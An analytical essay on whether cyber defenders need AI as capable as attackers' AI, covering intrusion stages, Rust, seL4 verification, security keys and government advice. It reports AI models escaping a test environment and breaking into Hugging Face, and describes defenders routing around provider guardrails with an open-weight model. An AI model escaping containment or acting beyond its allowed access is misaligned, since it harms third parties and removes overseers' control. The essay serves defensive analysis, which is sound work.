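# Whether cyber defenders need AI as capable as their attackers' AI

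## What capability parity means and where it would matter in an attack

Capability parity means that a defender's AI performs as well as the attacker's AI on the tasks that determine whether an attack succeeds. Attackers now use AI to find flaws in software and break into networks. Some defenders want equally capable AI in response. Others think they can withstand these attacks with weaker AI, or none, if they design their systems well, fix flaws promptly and monitor their networks closely.

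Until recently the question was mostly hypothetical. In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody had reported a real attack carried out from start to finish by an AI system alone. AI systems lost track of what they had done and could not reliably recover from simple errors without a human. Five months later OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September OpenAI placed a new model, GPT-6 Astra, at the "Critical" cyber level on its risk scale. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches that level if it can develop, without human help, working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Criminals and spies were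 also moving toward autonomous attacks. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Google's threat researchers in November identified, for the first time, attackers who had automated both finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved.

Then in December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network's machines had automated protection, but no human or AI was there to respond to alarms. The test is therefore evidence of how well barriers hold up by themselves, but it doesn't show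 what a competent defender would have done during the attack, with or without an AI of the same class.

### An intrusion from start to finish

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, sorted under fifteen goals. These range from reconnaissance to "impact", when the intruder manipulates or destroys systems and data. Few attacks need a separate step for each goal, and the example here is simplified. The target is a manufacturer with a public website, a portal for staff to log in from home, an office network, and a server full of customer records. The attacker wants to copy the records and then lock the originals for ransom.

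An attacker first looks for what an outsider can reach, such as the website, the portal, and perhaps a forgotten test server. All the points where an outsider can interact with a system make up its attack surface, and the defender's best move at this stage is to shrink it. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to take offline whatever does not need the internet and to know who owns everything that remains, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Neither step requires a capable AI model, and even an attacker using GPT-6.2 Astra can't reach a server that is no longer on the internet.

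The next stage is entry. Suppose that the portal has a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. The attacker needs an exploit, a working method of using that flaw. If the portal's maker knows about the flaw, there is probably a patch, a software change that removes it, and the manufacturer must install it before the attacker arrives. Haigh advises dealing with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. But the flaw may be a zero-day, one that the maker does not know about and has therefore not fixed. *Zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, also applies the idea to hardware and firmware. A zero-day can be removed before an attack only if someone on the defending side finds it first, and the capability of their AI plausibly matters a great deal in that search.

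Once inside, the intruder controls one machine, which probably doesn't hold valuable data such as customer records. The intruder then looks for passwords, keys and access tokens to reach other machines, since a valid login often makes further exploits unnecessary. Defenders can prepare by replacing passwords with passkeys, keeping administrator accounts separate and well guarded, and applying least privilege, the rule that each user, program and machine gets only the access its task requires. They can also plant fake credentials that no honest employee would use, so that any attempt to use one raises an alarm.

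With stolen credentials, the intruder begins lateral movement, which means moving from the first compromised machine to others. Internal barriers slow this down, but the defender still has to notice that an account is behaving oddly, decide whether the cause is an attack or an employee working late, and cut off the affected machines before the intruder reaches the records. Unlike the preparations in the earlier stages, this has to be done in real time, and it is the other point where the quality of the defender's AI could plausibly decide the outcome.

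If the intruder reaches the server, the defender can still block a large outgoing transfer, isolate the server, and restore the locked files from backups. A tested backup that the intruder cannot reach works just as well when an AI wrote the ransomware, but it does not help with records the intruder has already stolen.

After getting into a system, an attacker must still succeed at several steps in a row, and defenders have another chance to catch it at each one. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, repeats the old observation that defenders must secure vast attack surfaces while attackers "need only succeed once", but this is true only of entry. AI attackers have also been better at some steps than others. The Singaporean security firm Ensign InfoSecurity tested ten models that were among the most capable at the time, and all ten got into its test system,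 which Ensign called a "trivial task". At least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. However, Ensign published in August, before GPT-6 Astra came out, and the AISI result suggests that the weakness at later stages is shrinking.

### Five things that "parity" can mean

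If the manufacturer's head of security tells the board that the company needs parity with its attackers, she could mean at least five different things.

She could mean having the same model as the attackers. If they can get Claude Mythos, which Anthropic restricted because of its skill at finding flaws, she wants it too. She may not get it, because Anthropic's programme for defenders began with about 50 organisations and later grew to 200, according to R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New*, a think-tank commentary that argues against such tiered access. Even with the same model, the two sides would not be in the same position. In an example from R Street, a bank and an attacker use the same AI system to look for the bank's vulnerabilities, and the bank comes out ahead because it can point the system directly at its own source code.

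Or she could mean equal performance on a given task, which is the proper meaning of capability parity. Two sides can have parity on a task while using different models, because the gap between two models varies with the task. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, gives average success rates for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For evading detection, the rates are 52% and 51%. Performance also depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its work and checks its output. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine British government organisations scanned public code with frontier models. The organisers concluded that, with the right design, many near-frontier and frontier models scan code about equally well. They published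 no side-by-side scores, so this conclusion should be given only the weight of practitioners' judgement.

She could be talking about money. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and a model given more tokens can try more approaches. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the AISI network used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. The British government teams spent £13,000 in their month. Both sums are small for an organisation of any size, but equal budgets would not give equal coverage, because an attacker pays for one route into one network, while a defender pays to search everything it owns and then pays staff to check the results. The price of the model matters too. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the policy institute IAPS, criticises the AI companies' programmes for defenders because they offer expensive top models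 and neglect cheaper ones that are good enough at cyber work.

A fourth thing she might want is equal freedom from usage restrictions. Commercial AI services refuse many requests that look like hacking, and much defensive work looks like hacking. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly aggressive safeguards can hamper defenders. Attackers can avoid the problem by using an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone with the hardware run it where no provider can see. Defenders can do the same if they have prepared for it.

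She might also mean speed. Attackers with AI agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours, according to Google research described in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. A defender with a better model could still be slower, because someone has to approve a change, test it, and find a time to restart the machine. That time can be very hard to find at hospitals and utilities, which run all day.

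A defender can easily have one of these and lack another. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff investigating the July intrusion had access to frontier models but lacked permission to analyze the attacker's commands with them, because the providers' guardrails blocked it. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they had not planned to use, ran it on their own machines, and by their own estimate did in hours what would usually take days.

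### Necessary, sufficient or merely useful

Three claims about AI and defence sound alike, and people who argue about parity often slide between them.

The weakest claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that AI is useful to defenders. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response as uses, and the British code-scanning exercise produced 407 findings, some of them critical and previously unknown. But defenders could find AI useful without needing it, and even if they do need it, it may not have to be as capable as the attackers' AI.

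The claim that parity is necessary is far stronger. It means that a defender whose AI is less capable than the attacker's will lose, whatever else the defender does well. Evidence that AI helps defenders does not establish this. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that "we will have to embrace agentic defence". If he is right, defenders need AI agents, but not necessarily agents as capable as the attacker's. He also says that most attackers are still targeting known, unfixed flaws, only faster and on a larger scale. Testing whether parity is necessary would mean looking for defenders who held out against attackers with better AI, and for defenders who did everything else right but still lost.

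It is also unclear who needs parity. The manufacturer does not write its own login portal. If the portal's maker uses a frontier model to find the flaws and sends out patches, the manufacturer may only need to install them. Parity could then be necessary for some suppliers but not for every company that uses their products.

The remaining claim, that parity is sufficient for a defender to withstand an attack, already looks doubtful. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, a review of the months after Mythos appeared, finds that frontier models sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities but not their repair. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre likewise concluded from its own exercise that "finding isn't the same as fixing." A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI argues that if both sides have comparable tools, the advantage shifts to areas where people still add something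 that AI does not, such as niche skills or insider threats. Parity might still be necessary, however, because a company that cannot install its patches will be in trouble even with the best model but might be worse off without it.

### People with AI and AI on its own

An "AI-powered attacker" can be a person or group using AI, or an AI agent that attacks without being told to, as OpenAI's models did in July. A range of partly automated attacks falls between these two cases. Bengio and colleagues cite one, disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work and humans stepped in only at critical decisions.

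For much of a defender's work, it hardly matters whether the attacker is a person or an AI model, since a closed port blocks both. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written after the July intrusion, says that the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", are new but the moves are not. Even the difference in speed is smaller than it may seem, since the credential thieves who needed under six hours were people using AI agents.

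Some differences between human and AI attackers do matter. A human attacker has a motive, so a company can guess who might attack it and why, and the threat of arrest deters some attackers. A company has no such warning of an AI agent that strays out of a test, although the agent's developer can switch it off once alerted. AI models also seem easier to trick. In tests by the security firm Horizon3, 21 models fell for planted decoys 78.5% of the time, against 37% for human hackers, according to The Straits Times. This advantage for defenders may not last. Horizon3's own chief executive cautions that a capable attacker can still recognise a decoy, and a person steering an AI could notice decoys that the model would miss.

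The difference in access bears most directly on parity. According to the software company Elastic, the models behind the July intrusion included an unreleased one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was running them with reduced refusals for a test. No outside defender could have bought that model. If attacks can come from inside the laboratories that build the strongest AI, a defender who relies on having the same model as the attacker will sometimes be without it.

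### The three positions

One position is that the main defence is still controls that work regardless of the attacker's skill, with AI as an aid. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* comes close to this when it calls effective security controls "the best line of defence". A second position is that only equally capable AI can keep up with an AI attacker that adapts as it goes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* leans this way but asks for more than parity. It calls for a "defender's window" in which defenders get advanced AI before strong offensive capabilities spread. The third position is that defenders need capable AI because attacks have become too numerous and fast for human staff to handle, but that a somewhat weaker model can be enough if it has a good harness and can draw on the defenders' knowledge of their own systems.

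The disagreement between them is largely about facts: whether weaker models find the same flaws as stronger ones, whether anyone installs the fixes in time for that to matter, how long barriers hold against the strongest models, and whether a weaker AI can detect a stronger one moving through a network.

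## The case for defences that do not depend on matching the attacker

Suppose the manufacturer's login portal runs under an account with no permission to read customer records. If an intruder takes over the portal and requests a record from the file server, the server checks the account's permissions and refuses. It would refuse GPT-6.2 Astra as well as an unskilled human, because the check doesn't depend on the requester's skill. Better writing can fool a spam filter or a tired employee, but it can't change the permissions the server checks.

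People who think defenders can manage without matching the attacker's AI mainly argue that a correctly enforced rule blocks a forbidden request no matter how clever the request is. An attacker can still get past such a rule by stealing an authorised user's login, or by finding a mistake in the rule or in the software that enforces it, and more capable AI helps with both. But defenders can make stolen passwords useless and remove whole classes of mistakes, and these defences don't become weaker when the attacker's model improves.

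### How access rules work

Most of the theory behind these defences is fifty years old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the MIT computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for secure systems. University courses such as Levchenko's *CSE 127* (2017) still teach them.

Saltzer and Schroeder considered complete mediation the most basic principle. It requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, when administrators may be tempted to switch the checks off. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by storing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. For example, a website that relies on an old check might keep a dismissed employee logged in for a week.

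Under a related principle, fail-safe defaults, nobody has access unless a rule grants it, so mistakes tend to do less harm. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, someone complains and the administrator fixes it. If the system admits everyone except people on a list, and the administrator leaves someone off the list, that person gets in and perhaps nobody notices.

Least privilege limits what an attacker gains from any one success. If the portal's account can only check logins, taking over the portal gives the attacker little else. Auditors also have less to do, because they only need to look for possible misuse of a privilege in the programs that hold it. Isolation applies the same idea to whole programs or machines. In complete isolation, as Saltzer and Schroeder define it, no information or control can pass between compartments. Most useful systems can't work that way, so designers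 usually allow a few narrow channels and check what goes through them.

The principle of open design holds that a system's protection should depend on keys or passwords rather than on attackers' ignorance of how the system works, because keys and passwords are easier to keep secret. This principle matters more now that AI can read code quickly. A company that relied on nobody understanding its obscure old software has lost some protection as models have improved. A long random key would still protect it, since understanding the software doesn't reveal the key.

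### Memory-safe languages

Programmers who use C and C++, two older languages common in operating systems, have to manage memory largely by hand. If a program reserves space for 100 characters and copies in 200 without checking, the extra characters overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. An attacker who chooses the input carefully can sometimes overwrite data that controls what the program does next, and make it run the attacker's own instructions. Access rules then allow the attacker to do anything the program is permitted to do.

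Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors. Its compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, tracks which part of the program controls each piece of memory and rejects code that could use memory after releasing it. Some errors depend on the input, as with the 200 characters, so the finished program checks the length as it runs and stops before overwriting anything.

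Google has written a growing share of Android's new code in Rust. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 within about five years (The Hacker News, 2025). Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. It also reports that Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with its historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

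The exact ratio deserves little weight because it rests on a single flaw, and because the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if the true number of flaws in the Rust code were a hundred times higher, the gap would still be fifty-fold. Using Rust didn't slow Google's engineers down. They spent about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often.

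Rust doesn't prevent every vulnerability. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee safety. Programmers need these sections for tasks such as controlling hardware. The one flaw was in unsafe code, and Google caught it before release. It would have been unexploitable on phones with Android's default memory allocator (the component that hands out memory), which surrounds large blocks of memory with areas that programs can't access. More than four-fifths of Android's vulnerabilities are now unrelated to memory safety, so Rust's memory rules don't address them.

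Even so, having fewer flaws of one kind can make the others harder to exploit, because attackers often have to chain several flaws together. Vander Stoep argues that this is why a high density of memory-safety flaws undermines otherwise solid designs. An AI that is very good at chaining flaws still needs enough of them to form a chain.

### Formal verification

Formal verification aims to guarantee how a program behaves on every possible input, while testing shows only how it behaves on the inputs someone tried. Engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical description of what the program should do, and then construct a proof that the program always matches it. A separate program checks every step of the proof.

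A prominent example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. It has about 10,000 lines of C, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by its developers. They proved that the code can do only what its specification describes. A program running on seL4 can access an object only if it holds an unforgeable token that identifies the object and lists what the holder may do with it. The developers also proved that no program can gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it, or change data the policy doesn't let it change.

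DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tested this approach in a programme called HACMS. In 2013 a "red team" of professional hackers hired by DARPA broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked. Boeing's engineers had been confident that it could not be hacked, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. Boeing and the researchers then rebuilt the helicopter's mission-computer software on seL4, in isolated compartments. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have vulnerabilities, and gave it its own compartment.

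DARPA gave the red team six weeks to break in again, and the team failed. DARPA then gave it full control of the camera's compartment. The team also had all the code and documentation, but it still couldn't get out of the compartment. It failed again when the helicopter was in the air with people on board.

We couldn't learn much about what a frontier model could do from one human team's six weeks of failure alone. The proofs extend the result to stronger attackers because they cover every sequence of actions that a program in the camera's compartment could take, including ones that no human would think of. But they apply only where their assumptions hold. They assume that attackers cannot guess the cryptographic keys, and they don't cover radio jamming or timing channels, in which an attacker learns secrets from how long operations take. The last step, from the properties of the kernel to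 the safety of the whole aircraft, was an informal argument that no machine had checked.

### Phishing-resistant login

Neither Rust nor seL4 helps much if the attacker can log in as an administrator. Attackers commonly get that access by phishing, which means tricking someone into typing a password into a fake page. One-time codes from an app or a text message don't solve the problem, because the attacker can collect the code through the fake page too and enter it on the real site before it expires.

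A security key is a small device that protects against phishing by leaving employees with nothing useful to give away. The key holds a separate cryptographic secret for each website and never reveals it. When someone logs in, the site sends a random challenge for the key to sign, and the browser adds the page's address to what the key signs. On a fake page the address is wrong, so the real site rejects the signature. An employee fooled by a phishing message therefore can't hand over a working login, however persuasive AI makes the message. Passkeys stored on a phone or laptop work the same way.

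In the summer of 2022, very similar phishing attacks hit Twilio, a communications company, and Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites. The attackers got into Twilio. Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) reports that three Cloudflare employees fell for the messages and entered their credentials, but every employee had a security key, and the attackers could not log in to any of the company's systems.

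A larger example is Google, which began requiring security keys for all its staff in early 2017. By July 2018 it had more than 85,000 employees and no reported or confirmed account takeovers since the change, it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018). A company's word about its own security is weak evidence by itself, but a year-long study of Google's users supports it. Google's *New research* (2019) describes the study, done with two universities, in which codes sent by text message blocked 76% of targeted attacks and prompts on the user's phone blocked 90%. Nobody who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing. People who choose to use security keys are probably more careful than most, so some of that difference may be due to the users.

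Security keys protect the login and little else. An attacker can still persuade an employee to install malicious software, or steal the token that keeps a browser logged in. People also lose things, and in one experiment by Google, 38% of users didn't have access to their phone when asked to confirm a login with it. Companies therefore need a way to let locked-out staff back in, and an attacker who can talk the help desk into resetting an account doesn't need the key.

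### What governments and Cloudflare advised in 2026

Official advice since Claude Mythos appeared has mostly followed this reasoning. The guidance NCSC New Zealand published in April lists ordinary measures: segmenting networks, uninstalling unused applications, disabling unused accounts, using multi-factor authentication, and patching often, starting with internet-facing systems. The agency's later quarterly report, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, acknowledges that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in major operating systems and browsers, but gives the same advice.

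In June the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will transform both attack and defence within months. Yet the agencies ask leaders to take five actions that they admit are "not new", which are to reduce their attack surface, patch faster, deal with unsupported old systems, tighten control over access, and prepare for incidents. The agencies also want defenders to use AI, since their adversaries already do, but they don't ask for AI of equal capability, and they put getting the basics right ahead of having the most tools.

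The agencies' advice is the judgement of experienced people, but it doesn't prove that the basics are enough, and the agencies themselves expect breaches. The evidence would also support more specific advice. New Zealand's guidance recommends multi-factor authentication and the Five Eyes statement recommends "strong authentication", but neither specifies the phishing-resistant kind, so a company that sends codes by text message could say it had followed both.

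Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026), also published in June, makes a more detailed case, arguing that the architecture around a vulnerability matters more than the speed of the patch. Models like Mythos find flaws and build exploits faster, but each layer of defence can still limit what an intruder sees or reaches next. Cloudflare checks an employee's identity and permissions on every request to an internal application, even requests from inside its own network. When one of its engineers released a misconfigured tool, only that tool was exposed, whereas on an undivided network everything nearby would have been exposed too.

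Another of its layers applies fail-safe defaults. Engineers describe what a valid request to a service looks like, and the system rejects everything else. An AI can produce thousands of variations on an attack, but any that don't fit the description fail. Cloudflare claims that this neutralises the advantage of frontier models, but that is too strong, because a harmful request can be valid in form. If the manufacturer's website lets any customer view any order by changing the order number, the attacker's request looks exactly like an ordinary customer's.

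Cloudflare has an interest in the argument because, as it acknowledges, it sells almost every layer it describes. The incident with the misconfigured tool was also an accident, not an attack. Cloudflare's internal red team does assume that the outer defences have failed and looks at how far one stolen identity could reach, but Cloudflare gives no figures for how often the team gets further than it should.

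### Wrong specifications, old systems and missing checks

A proof guarantees only what its specification states. The HACMS researchers built an autopilot that accepted a command only if it was authenticated and correctly formed. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that this protects only against malformed messages, and describes a kind of attack that threatens the HACMS approach. An authenticated, correctly formed command to fly into a hillside would satisfy the rule. Capable AI might be good at finding such gaps between what engineers proved and what they wanted. Verification still makes the attacker's search harder, because the attacker can no longer rely on ordinary coding errors and has to find something that the specification or its assumptions left out.

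Another objection is that most organisations can't rebuild their existing systems. Android's improvement took Google years. For HACMS, researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code in a hobbyist's drone before they started on the helicopter. The manufacturer in the example may depend on factory machines whose software nobody maintains any more.

Neither project replaced all of its existing code. Google concentrated on new code. Boeing's engineers first moved the helicopter's old software unchanged into a single compartment on seL4, then split it into several, and finally rewrote only the parts that mattered most. Boeing's own staff, rather than verification specialists, did most of this work. But they had the source code and DARPA's support, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* concedes that the method works only where isolation can enforce the property that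 matters. A company that buys its software can usually do no more than put an old machine on a separate network segment, which is worth doing but doesn't come with a formal proof of isolation.

Controls are also seldom complete. Both Google and the seL4 developers admit that their checks leave gaps, and ordinary systems have far more. By 1975, testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems and had found a way to get unauthorised access in every one. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that year that this was because a designer has to prevent all unauthorised actions, and no complete method existed for building large systems without flaws.

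Practice still falls short of the principles. Smith (2012) found in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that least privilege had become standard in security work, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". The lack of complete mediation is a serious problem for the engineering view, because a rule only works as a barrier if the system checks it every time. Suppose a company has 10,000 access rules and enforces all but ten correctly. A human attacker might give up before finding one of the ten, but an AI that can test every rule with little effort probably won't. AISI's hardened network also had automated protection, and GPT-6.2 Astra still took it over. The argument that a correct rule stops any attacker is sound, but it doesn't show how many defenders can get enough of their rules right.

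### Where this view relies on AI

Defenders can use AI to look for the ten bad rules themselves, and people who put architecture first generally want them to. Cloudflare uses frontier models alongside human testers to attack its own defences. It also uses a machine-learning system to score incoming requests by how closely they resemble past attacks. NCSC New Zealand suggests that developers have frontier models review their code, including its open-source components, before each update. It also advises organisations to ask whether and how their suppliers use AI to find vulnerabilities. Matching the attacker's AI could matter for this kind of checking, even when it doesn't matter for the barriers, if a weaker model misses gaps that the attacker's model would find.

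AI could also speed up verification, which the seL4 developers say takes too much effort for widespread use. A proof checker applies the same rules to an AI's proof as to a human's, so even an untrustworthy model can't get a false proof past a sound checker. A better model would let engineers verify more software, but the guarantee for each program wouldn't depend on which model wrote the proof. People would still have to make sure that the specification describes what they want.

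Using AI to translate old C code into Rust offers only part of this protection. The compiler would reject most memory errors, but it wouldn't check that the new program does the same job as the old one. Cloudflare had a similar problem when it let an AI coding assistant write patches for its own bugs. Some patches fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else the code depended on. Engineers therefore still need thorough tests and people who know the software, but they can do this work before an attack begins, without having to respond to each action an intruder takes.

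## The case that adaptive AI attackers call for equally capable AI defenders

A company can prepare barriers and fixes only against attacks that its engineers foresee. People who argue for parity worry that an attacker who hits a barrier will work out why the attempt failed and try something nobody prepared for. An AI agent can do this many times an hour.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

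1. Static defences stop attacks that somebody has already seen or imagined.
2. An AI attacker probes a network, learns from what fails, and changes its method.
3. It does so faster than human staff can respond, so the defender has to respond with AI.
4. A defending AI that reasons less well than the attacker will misread the attack or choose the wrong response.
5. Defenders therefore need AI as capable as the attacker's.

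The claim about static defences applies best to signature detection, which recognises an attack by a fixed pattern from earlier attacks. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, reports that in July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to generate its commands while it ran. The commands for exploring a machine and stealing its data could differ from one victim to the next, so a filter that matches known commands might easily miss them.

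Other defences don't depend on past attacks in this way. Behavioural detection, which recognises an attack by what it does, can catch a new method if the result looks odd, as when a payroll clerk's account copies engineering files. Access rules also stop requests that nobody anticipated, unless the rules contain mistakes or the attacker has a stolen login.

AI attackers adapt, but until recently they did so poorly in long attacks. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes AISI tests in which earlier models lost track as operations grew longer and repeated approaches that had already failed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6 came out, completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts. According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, agents now keep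 what they learn from one session to the next and use it to connect separate weaknesses.

Good evidence also supports the claim about speed. IAPS cites a public tracker in which the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. The average covers only exploited flaws, and IAPS says only that AI is probably contributing to the fall. Still, companies can't safely wait over a weekend to discuss a newly disclosed flaw.

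So far this argument supports automating defence, which a fast but less capable AI could also do. The case for equal capability depends mainly on the claim that a defending AI will lose if it reasons less well than the attacker. This claim is plausible. An intruder that understands a network can make each action look like routine administration, so the defending AI has to work out the purpose of the whole series. A weaker model might classify the activity as harmless. If its operators make it more sensitive to compensate, it might lock out honest employees until someone turns it off. Attackers can also practise against any model they can obtain and learn beforehand what it misses.

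But a defender can sometimes stop an intruder without understanding the intruder's plan, for example by locking one stolen account. So even if the argument is right about adaptation and speed, defenders may not need AI as capable as their attackers'.

### Speed, scale, scope and sophistication

An October 2025 Schneier on Security essay argues that an AI agent can be useful to an attacker without being better than a human at the task. It only has to excel in one of four dimensions, which are roughly how quickly it works (speed), how many targets it can handle at once (scale), how much of an attack it can carry out (scope) and how difficult its individual tasks can be (sophistication). The authors thought the most skilled humans still had an edge, but expected AI to excel in all four dimensions eventually.

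The authors don't discuss which of these dimensions require an equally capable defender, but probably only some do. A defender can match speed and scale by running many copies of a cheaper model, and a good harness may help with scope. Sophistication depends much more on the model itself. If criminals use AI mostly to send more attacks at more companies, defenders have a reason to automate but may not need the best model.

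The essay suggests that attackers could search for new vulnerabilities during an operation instead of months in advance, a more worrying possibility for defenders who rely on barriers. Suppose an intruder in the manufacturer's network reaches a firewall with no known flaws. A human would probably look for a way around it, but a capable AI might study the firewall's software and find a zero-day vulnerability that afternoon.

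The essay also describes four overlapping phases in which AI might change defence. First, AI lets far more people find flaws, much as the tool IDA Pro made reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code) accessible to more people. Companies then make this research a routine operation, which the authors call "VulnOps". Next, finding and repairing flaws becomes a standard stage of software development, so many flaws never reach customers. In the last phase, the "self-healing network", organisations find and patch flaws in the software they run, including software they bought, without waiting for the vendor. The authors point out that customers who patch a vendor's product themselves may break it, and that it's unclear who would then be liable.

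They call all of this speculation. Every phase is about finding and fixing flaws, and none involves an AI fighting an intruder in real time. A defender with a weaker model could follow the same programme and would fall behind only to the extent that its model missed flaws or wrote bad patches.

### What institutions ask for

Most institutions that want more AI in defence do not say that it must be as capable as the attacker's. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the position of Britain's NCSC as being that defenders will succeed only if they adopt AI at least as quickly as their adversaries. A defender could meet that standard with a weaker model. AISI, in its joint work with the NCSC on AI for defence, likewise wants organisations to lay foundations now that will help them "retain a defender advantage" as models improve.

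The official plan that most resembles the parity view is the Cyber Shield, which the NCSC is developing with the UK's science and technology department. Futurescot, a news site, describes a system in which "red" AI agents look for weaknesses while "blue" agents detect intruders, contain them and fix problems at machine speed. Each organisation would control its own agents, which would cooperate with other organisations' agents across the country. The NCSC lists six capabilities that the system needs, including AI that system owners can trust to make safe changes to live systems at scale. Some of the six require further research. The Shield would use frontier models, but the emphasis is on reliability and coordination, which a more capable model doesn't automatically provide.

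Two academic contributions come closer to claiming that defenders need equally capable AI. Aybars Tuncdogan argues in RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* that human experts can't simply substitute for the new tools, so access to these tools "will become necessary to meet the new defensive baseline". Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, say that a country whose defenders lack equivalents to the frontier models its adversaries attack with is like an underfunded organisation stuck with old systems. But Tuncdogan recommends local open-source models for the most sensitive work, even though he expects commercial ones to stay ahead on some tasks. He therefore can't think that every defensive task needs the best model.

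The AI companies have also endorsed something weaker than parity. OpenAI's open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks organisations to use "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage" and save frontier models for the hardest problems. More than 100 companies and organisations signed it, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Another AI open letter arrives, but this one is different*. The letter also calls for least privilege, strong access controls and upgrades to old systems, which people who hold the engineering view would want anyway.

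### The defender's window

Some AI developers want defenders to have better AI than attackers, at least for a while. In *The Defender's Window*, a post from August 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman argues that defenders have a limited time to fix their systems before attackers get comparable tools. He wrote it after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He says that OpenAI had released its strongest cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, but that other companies had since published open-weight models only a few months behind.

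OpenAI says defenders have two structural advantages in this period. They can let AI agents read their own source code, and they can use frontier models while most attackers are limited to open-weight ones. Its October 2026 blueprint calls the advantage "meaningful but potentially temporary". OpenAI uses the blueprint to ask governments to put security requirements on model developers, on companies that host models or build products on them, and on users. It also asks them to deal with old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance.

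The timing argument works best for flaws that have built up over years. If a frontier model can find a flaw in the manufacturer's portal today, an open-weight model will probably be able to find it some months later, and by then the manufacturer should have removed it. Using this head start takes a lot of work. Even with its own latest cyber models, OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people to search and repair its systems in what it called a code red. Agents wrote all the patches, but people still reviewed the consequential changes.

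OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument. On its page about the closing window, it advises readers to apply for its cyber models and directs existing customers to their account team. But Brockman also tells readers that competitors' tools are worth evaluating, and that the choice of tool matters less than giving defenders capable AI soon. In his own example, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 issues on his personal website in about 15 minutes, though he thought many probably weren't exploitable on their own.

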